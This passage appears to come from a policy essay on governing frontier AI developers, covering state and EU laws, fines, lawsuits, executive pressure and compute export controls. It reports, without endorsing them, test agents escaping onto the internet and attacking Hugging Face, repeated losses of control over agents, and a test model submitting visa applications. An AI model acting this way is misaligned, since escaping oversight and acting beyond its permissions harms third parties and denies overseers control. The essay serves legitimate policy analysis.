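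OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the main Chinese developers was on the list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

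| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that put models on the EU market, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
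| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the fines amount to

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A developer with half the combined revenue, $50 billion a year, takes in that much about every ten minutes.

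A developer that committed one violation would usually commit others. The California attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if each loss of control counted as a violation, which is unlikely given the narrow definition of an incident, 80 penalties would total $80 million, or about 14 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

For a company earning $50 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, which is 11 days' revenue and 1,500 times California's maximum penalty. But the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which understates the size of a fast-growing company. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $390 million. Google could be fined up to about $12 billion, or 3% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of about $400 billion, if the Commission counted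 the whole group.

In the earlier example, a breach was worth $100 billion to a developer, so a $1.5 billion fine would cancel only 1.5% of the gain, even if it were sure to be imposed. Losing access to the European market for a year would cost more. If Europe supplied a fifth of the revenue of the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $10 billion.

A modest fine and the embarrassment of a lawsuit may still be enough to make developers carry out routine duties, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident. The fines are too small only when a decision could make a developer lose its lead, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies when a developer must stop training.

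### What the laws measure, and what they leave out

Whether the laws apply to a developer depends on its computing power, its revenue, whether it puts a model on the market, and conduct such as making a false statement. The developer's ultimate goals do not matter, so a founder who hopes AI will replace humanity has the same legal duties as one with purely commercial goals.

Basing laws on compute and revenue rather than on founders' beliefs is probably the right choice, because officials can measure compute and revenue. A law aimed at beliefs would lead founders to hide them and, in the United States, would raise constitutional free-speech problems. The drawback is that a founder who values winning at $100 trillion would face a fine designed to deter an ordinary company.

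The commercial developer meets all of these tests. The mission-driven lab has trained a large enough model to count as a frontier developer in California, but it has no revenue, so it isn't a large frontier developer. SB 53 therefore doesn't require it to have a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of its internal models. It must still report critical incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no penalty for smaller developers that break these rules.

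However, SB 53 adds the revenue of a lab's affiliates, meaning companies under common control with it, to the lab's own. The lab would therefore count as large if its founder also controlled a car company with $500 million in sales. Investors who share the founder's purpose wouldn't bring the lab over the threshold unless they controlled it.

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to the lab whatever its revenue. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and those employees can sue if the lab retaliates. The lab's other researchers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. When a lab has a few hundred specialists and no customers, officials may be most likely to learn of a danger through an employee's complaint.

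In Europe the lab would have even fewer duties. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the lab doesn't plan to sell anything before it builds superintelligence. A company with products can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, though its main concern was data protection.

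California may close part of this gap. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they propose that:

- the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards
- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
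- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Testing during training would cover a lab that never releases anything, unless lawmakers added another revenue threshold. The cap comes closer than any existing law to regulating a singularity, because it targets the process that is supposed to produce one. It would apply whether the developer wanted a singularity or just wanted to spend less on engineers. Newsom leaves office in January, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick action on legislation. The lobbying that weakened SB 53 and the RAISE Act is likely to be fiercer this time, since these proposals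 would require much more.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

The United States has no federal law specifically governing frontier models. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, opponents in Congress blocked a bill on government review of these models. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. President Trump also opposed legislation at the time.

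The bills have since become more ambitious. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three:

- the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, under which a developer would need a government licence to release an advanced model
- the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three members of the House
- the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, which is the least prescriptive of the three

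All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. A block would be a much stronger sanction than a fine because a developer couldn't pay to lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A ban on building superintelligence would target the work of a mission-driven lab, which a licence for release would miss.

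The federal government could also weaken existing rules. In 2025 House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, for example by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment, as Mondaq explains. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court to block one. Congress could override SB 53, which provides that it gives way to federal law.

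None of the three new bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". Companies can still challenge those laws in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports xAI's argument that having to disclose its training data would destroy its trade secrets.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

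Older laws may prove more dangerous to developers than the new ones. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. Fifteen states have demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

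California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 29 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

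The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication separately. That is how California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A judge can also order a company to stop a practice. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking for an order against risky testing as well as for money. Such an order could constrain how OpenAI develops its models, which SB 53's penalties can't do.

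OpenAI told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The objection about consistency is fair, but it also suggests that the other labs could face similar suits. The allegations are only one side's account, and no court has yet decided the case.

The case also shows how hard it is to investigate a private research programme. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state with subpoena power has trouble finding out what happened after a public attack, it must be even less likely to detect a quiet breach, so p, the chance of detection in the condition for compliance, is small.

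A class action over the same attack relies on California's computer-crime law, which lets the owners of computers and data sue intruders for their losses. A legal charity and a law firm filed it and, according to Duball, argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A California law in force since January 2026 supports them by barring defendants from escaping liability on the ground that an AI acted on its own. But the computer-crime law punishes people who "knowingly" gain access without permission, and OpenAI can argue that nobody there knew. If liability depends on knowledge, a developer that monitors its agents poorly might be in a better legal position than one that monitors them closely.

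Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed before the attack, seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state's Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could matter to the founder of the mission-driven lab, who has no company revenue to lose but has a fortune and a reputation.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier development

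On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their case rests partly on California's unfair-competition laws, and they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

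A court order would bind the five companies more firmly than any guideline, because a judge can hold an executive who disobeys it in contempt. But private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must show that they have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to divert staff time to counter the unfair practice, so the nonprofits may be able to sue. They would then have to persuade a judge to halt the main activity of several of the world's most valuable companies over a harm that has not yet happened, a step Congress has so far declined to take.

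Even if the plaintiffs won, the order wouldn't apply to the Chinese developers. The suit may also discourage executives from warning the public about catastrophe, because company lawyers will advise them to stop if such warnings become evidence in court.

### Pressure without a statute

The Trump administration has influenced developers without a new law from Congress. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a break with an earlier hands-off approach.

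A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the framework for these reviews, and the White House has said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that companies take part because they judge that resisting would be worse for them. During the first two months, OpenAI restricted access to its GPT-5.6 model for two weeks, and an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

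The shutdown bound a developer more clearly than any other government action in this account. Anthropic lost the use of its best products for nearly three weeks, and its customers lost a supplier they depended on. The government used existing powers over exports, not a law on AI safety. De Mooy points out that it published no criteria for the decision and no path to reinstatement, so other developers could see that the government was powerful but not what they should do differently.

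In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers report incidents. Its leaders warned they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It also began planning a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

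The demand probably has no legal force of its own, though it sounds like an order. Stan names no statute or penalty behind it and relays a report that the task force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create mandatory duties or penalties unless an existing law already gives the president that power. Still, a developer that had watched the government switch off Anthropic's models might well treat the demand as compulsory. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force has 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

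In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. On 5 December they announced that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026).

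The companies thus accepted the easier part of the request, at least in public, and may have had good reasons to refuse the rest. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs, so slowing research could leave defenders less prepared.

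### When the state punishes restraint

Governments sometimes push developers to be less cautious. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government can designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel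 designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

Anthropic's limits are more binding than most of the promises described earlier, because the company kept them when a powerful customer demanded that it drop them. Its motives may have been mixed, since some employees and customers probably admired the refusal. But the government's response made restraint more expensive, and other developers now know that they can lose defence business by keeping a safety limit.

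The government also has a reasonable argument. Elected officials, not a company's founders, are supposed to decide how a democracy fights its wars, and any army would worry about a supplier that can alter a weapon's behaviour remotely. But a reckless government could use the same argument to remove any limit it disliked, and the developers' own limits might then be the only ones left.

### Can governments regulate these companies well?

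Companies have helped shape most of the rules that apply to them. Industry lobbying weakened SB 53, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, and Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord. Newsom has accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". OpenAI's support for California's audit laws and for mandatory national rules could be sincere or a way to get rules that an established company can easily afford.

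Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, doesn't explain everything. SB 53 puts its main duties on companies with large revenues, so it doesn't protect them from small competitors. Software and technology trade groups opposed many of these bills. California also sued OpenAI two months after the company endorsed the state's audit laws.

Politicians can capture a regulator too. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been told to report informally to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The administration had reportedly told the department's testers earlier to stop publishing their assessments, which adds to the worry. If testers answer to the president's staff, a favoured company might receive a gentler review than one that has fought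 the Pentagon.

Publishing the NSA's tests would let developers train their models to pass them and show attackers which weaknesses the agency looks for. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified. But for decades, export controls have combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment, so companies knew when the rules applied to them. De Mooy wants the same approach for AI, with published triggers for a review, a time limit after which the company may release its model, written reasons, a right of appeal, and annual statistics on the outcomes.

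SB 53 also keeps some safety information secret. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law, and companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that shows how many incidents occurred but does not name the companies involved.

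Trump has given another reason to leave the companies alone. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters in September, adding that they were very complex. His point has some merit, because even the people who build these models can't fully explain how they work, and the labs can pay experts far more than any government can.

A regulator can check whether a developer tested its model in a secure environment without understanding the model's inner workings. Car safety agencies crash-test cars without designing engines, and the British government's AI Security Institute already measures how well frontier models can hack. The companies' own understanding is also limited. According to CyberScoop, METR told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, noticed the attack in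 July.

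## Controls on computing power

Counting a developer's chips takes even less understanding of its models than checking how it tests them. A government that controlled the supply of chips could also make some training runs impossible, instead of trying to deter them with fines.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people an AI developer also needs, and found compute the easiest to govern. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Chips can be counted and their speed is known, while nobody has a good measure of a researcher's talent. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. An algorithm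 stops being excludable once somebody publishes it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

A few companies also dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, and in 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, but they too depend on TSMC.

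Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate how much power a data center's computers could draw. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They identified the cooling units, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and calculated the power from that. They excluded one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts, and signs such as water vapour and moving fans suggested that three of them were running.

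From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye concluded that the three buildings held about 113,000 chips, which together match 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. (With the figure of 1.5 million H100s given earlier for Colossus 2, it would be nearer 5%.)

The estimate ranges widely, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips in a building are training a model, or which one. Sastry and colleagues say a developer could hide a data centre underground or within another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

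### How a compute threshold works

Laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act use training compute to pick out the most powerful models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training starts:

**C = 6ND**

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

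A model with 10¹² parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens of training data therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is 18 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and nearly twice California's 10²⁶. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. If this model used a tenth of its parameters per token, C would be 1.8 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

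An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, the run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five days on Colossus 2 and about two months on Horinger. A Chinese developer using Horinger could train a model that exceeds both thresholds, but it would get far fewer attempts than one using Colossus 2.

### How thresholds age

Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given result. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in 2.1 years. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate for language models in 2024, finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

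| Years from now | Compute for a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Largest run, if it is 10²⁶ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

A fixed threshold therefore misses small models that can do what only much larger models could do before, and it covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep up with capabilities, but raise it fivefold to cover only the frontier.

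Developers can also improve a model in ways that the formula misses, such as reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only the initial training, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as the initial training. The EU and California both count the later stages, so a developer can't escape their thresholds just by shifting compute from one stage to another.

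Neither threshold counts the compute that a model uses when it answers. A model that thinks for longer or tries many answers can perform better than its training compute would suggest. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The gains can level off, and a GPT-4-level model might gain little from 100,000 times as much compute per answer. Including this compute would make a threshold depend on how people use the model, which a regulator can't know when training ends.

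Developers can also get around a compute threshold by building on existing models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one and gets similar abilities with much less compute. A developer can also fine-tune an open model, typically with less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Both methods mainly help developers who are behind, since the leading developer has no stronger model to build on.

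Training can also be spread over many sites. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* criticises proposals that would require data centres to check a customer's identity only if the customer rents enough compute to train a model above the threshold. A developer that split a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among 20 data centres would use 9 × 10²⁴ at each, less than either threshold. The developer's legal duties would still apply to the whole run, but no single data centre could detect it.

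### Are thresholds still worth having?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Smaller models also often outperform much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

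Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but none of these links is perfect. They defend thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they would base precautions on tests of the model. Compute is practical as a filter because the developer knows the figure before training, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model, and a developer can't reduce it without making the model worse, unless it finds a better algorithm.

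The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker mostly criticizes using compute to measure danger, which Heim and Koessler don't recommend. Hooker also compares newer models with older ones, which shows that methods improve over time but not that a developer using today's methods would gain nothing from ten times the compute. But a first filter is useful only if further checks follow it. Hooker's moving threshold would keep the number of models to check manageable, though a developer might not know until the end of the year whether it had exceeded the threshold.

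The erosion of compute thresholds matters less for frontier developers than this debate suggests, because their largest training runs are the least likely to be missed. Some months or years later, followers will train models as capable as today's best using less compute than the threshold.

### Export controls

Export controls are the most developed way to control computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the policy has changed direction repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

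In January 2026 the US government relaxed its controls on China as well. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, officials would now consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming they should be refused. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers receive (Federal Register, 2026). *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

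A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again by targeting rented computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export agency, set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

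That limit is low, since at the rate assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and about 19 years to perform 1.8 × 10²⁶. The rule also counts together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's chips between two connected buildings. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

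Under the same rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to customers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them.

China has not been able to replace the missing chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's total supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Horinger is still growing, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028,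 at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

### Smuggling and rented chips

The controls do not stop all chip smuggling. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anybody was diverting AI chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, roughly five times the capacity of the four buildings at Horinger. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. The figures can differ because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia appears only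 in China's figures. The average server coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000, a price typical of AI systems.

The trade category also covers ordinary servers, and SemiAnalysis, the research firm that made the estimate, sells this kind of data. But the price is hard to explain without many AI chips, and Nvidia no longer denies the problem. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

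China may have gained even more computing power by renting it. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (October 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that Chinese companies had remote access to foreign compute equal to about a million H100s, or 12 Horingers, and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came before the November rule, which should lower the 2027 figure if officials enforce it well. But according to Nanos and colleagues, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

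Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The act would extend export controls to rented chips.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. For example, a customer that runs 50,000 H100s for 100 days could have trained a model with about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider can report this to a regulator without seeing the customer's data or code, although the number alone doesn't show whether the chips were training one model or serving millions of users.

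The November rule already requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who their customers are, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries, as quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. These checks cover Chinese ownership, not dangerous training runs. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required providers to check any customer that rented enough compute to train a model the bill covered. The Commerce Department also proposed identity checks that year.

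A general duty on cloud providers to report large training runs would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. It would be less effective against Google, which would be reporting on its own runs. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so these providers would have a financial stake in what they reported.

### Checks inside the chip

A chip could also help verify its own location. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A few servers in different places can narrow down which country the chip is in. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location check. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had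 built tracking software that customers could choose to install.

Location checks would make smuggling riskier, but they don't work on a chip that never goes online, and they don't show what a chip is doing. Sastry and colleagues describe more ambitious controls, such as limiting how many chips can connect to each other, or requiring several parties to consent before chips will perform a very large training run. Some of these controls still need basic research, and data centres are already full of chips without them.

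### Licences for training runs

None of the laws described earlier requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Under a licensing system, the developer would tell a regulator the size and location of a planned training run, and the regulator could refuse or set conditions, such as tests at certain points during training. Cloud providers would turn away large customers without a licence.

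*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds at which developers would have to pause. It uses compute as the main trigger because tests can't cover every danger an advanced model might pose, and it would let regulators change the thresholds quickly as algorithms improve. But lowering the thresholds could bring many more companies under supervision. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing power for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run cost about $70 million in 2024, and for a 10²⁵ FLOP run about $7 million. If a regulator lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ over two years to keep pace with algorithms, it would go from supervising a few rich companies to supervising every company with a few million dollars to spend on a model.

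### The developers that already have the chips

Existing controls mainly keep chips from outsiders, while the leading developers already own or rent theirs. The November rule exempts American customers abroad. The January rule even requires an exporter to show that selling to China won't leave American customers short of chips. Export policy has, if anything, increased the supply of chips to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

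Export controls could still make restraint easier for American developers. If the controls kept Chinese developers a year behind instead of three to seven months, an American developer could pause for longer before a Chinese one overtook it. But they do nothing about the rivalry among American developers, who can all buy the same chips.

Compute rules bind frontier developers only if a government is willing to deny them chips or set conditions for supplying them. The US government showed that it can act against a domestic developer when it shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. It has not used its control over chips in a similar way, and officials who see AI as a contest with China have an obvious reason not to.

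Refusing to sell a developer more chips would also work slowly. A lab with 100,000 H100s could finish the run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 52 days. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, the same chips could then do as much training as 300,000 can today. The lab would fall behind rivals that kept buying, but its models would keep improving. To stop the lab altogether, a government would have to supervise its data centres or cut off their power.

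Restricting access to computing power is probably the most effective constraint on the mission-driven lab, which faces few other pressures. If the lab rents its chips, a cloud provider could cut it off within hours. The commercial developer is just as vulnerable and would be hurt sooner, because without chips it can't serve the customers who pay for its next model. But it also has more ways to resist, since its customers, suppliers and shareholders would all lobby against the decision.

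### The risk of concentrating power

Whoever can switch off a developer's chips can also decide who gets to build superintelligence. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the main risks of governing compute, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. A licence could protect current leaders from newcomers, and an administration could use it to punish a developer for the wrong reasons. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use, for example, an official with control over chips could have threatened to stop the company's work entirely.

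But power over compute is already concentrated in companies that answer to fewer people than a government does. When chips are scarce, Nvidia and a handful of cloud providers choose who gets them. A public authority with published criteria and a right of appeal might well be less arbitrary. Much depends on how the control works. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing, review the controls regularly, and use them only for dangers serious enough to justify acting in advance. Such a rule would apply to a few dozen buildings. Secret discretion over everyone's chips, of the kind the government has exercised over model releases, would be much more dangerous.

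Huawei makes and owns the chips at Horinger, so even a well-designed American licence would not apply there. An American government asked to restrain its own developers will want to know what Chinese developers would do in the meantime.

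## Agreements between rival companies and rival states

Under conditional restraint, each party holds back as long as it can see that the others are holding back too. This suits developers in an assurance game, who would rather all slow down than all race. It also asks less of them than Anthropic's old commitment to pause, because nobody has to stop alone. Such an agreement needs:

- a limit that every party measures in the same way
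- a way to check that each party stays within it
- a response to breaches that leaves a cheat no better off
- a membership that includes anyone who could take the lead while the others wait

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came close to meeting these conditions. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, which together had most of the world's large warships, capped the total tonnage of their battleships, which are hard to hide. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. But the treaty set no total for cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. Japan resented its quota, which was three-fifths of America's, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Proposals to slow down AI face both problems, because developers could shift their efforts to whatever isn't limited, and a party that resents its limits could withdraw.

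### Amodei's plan

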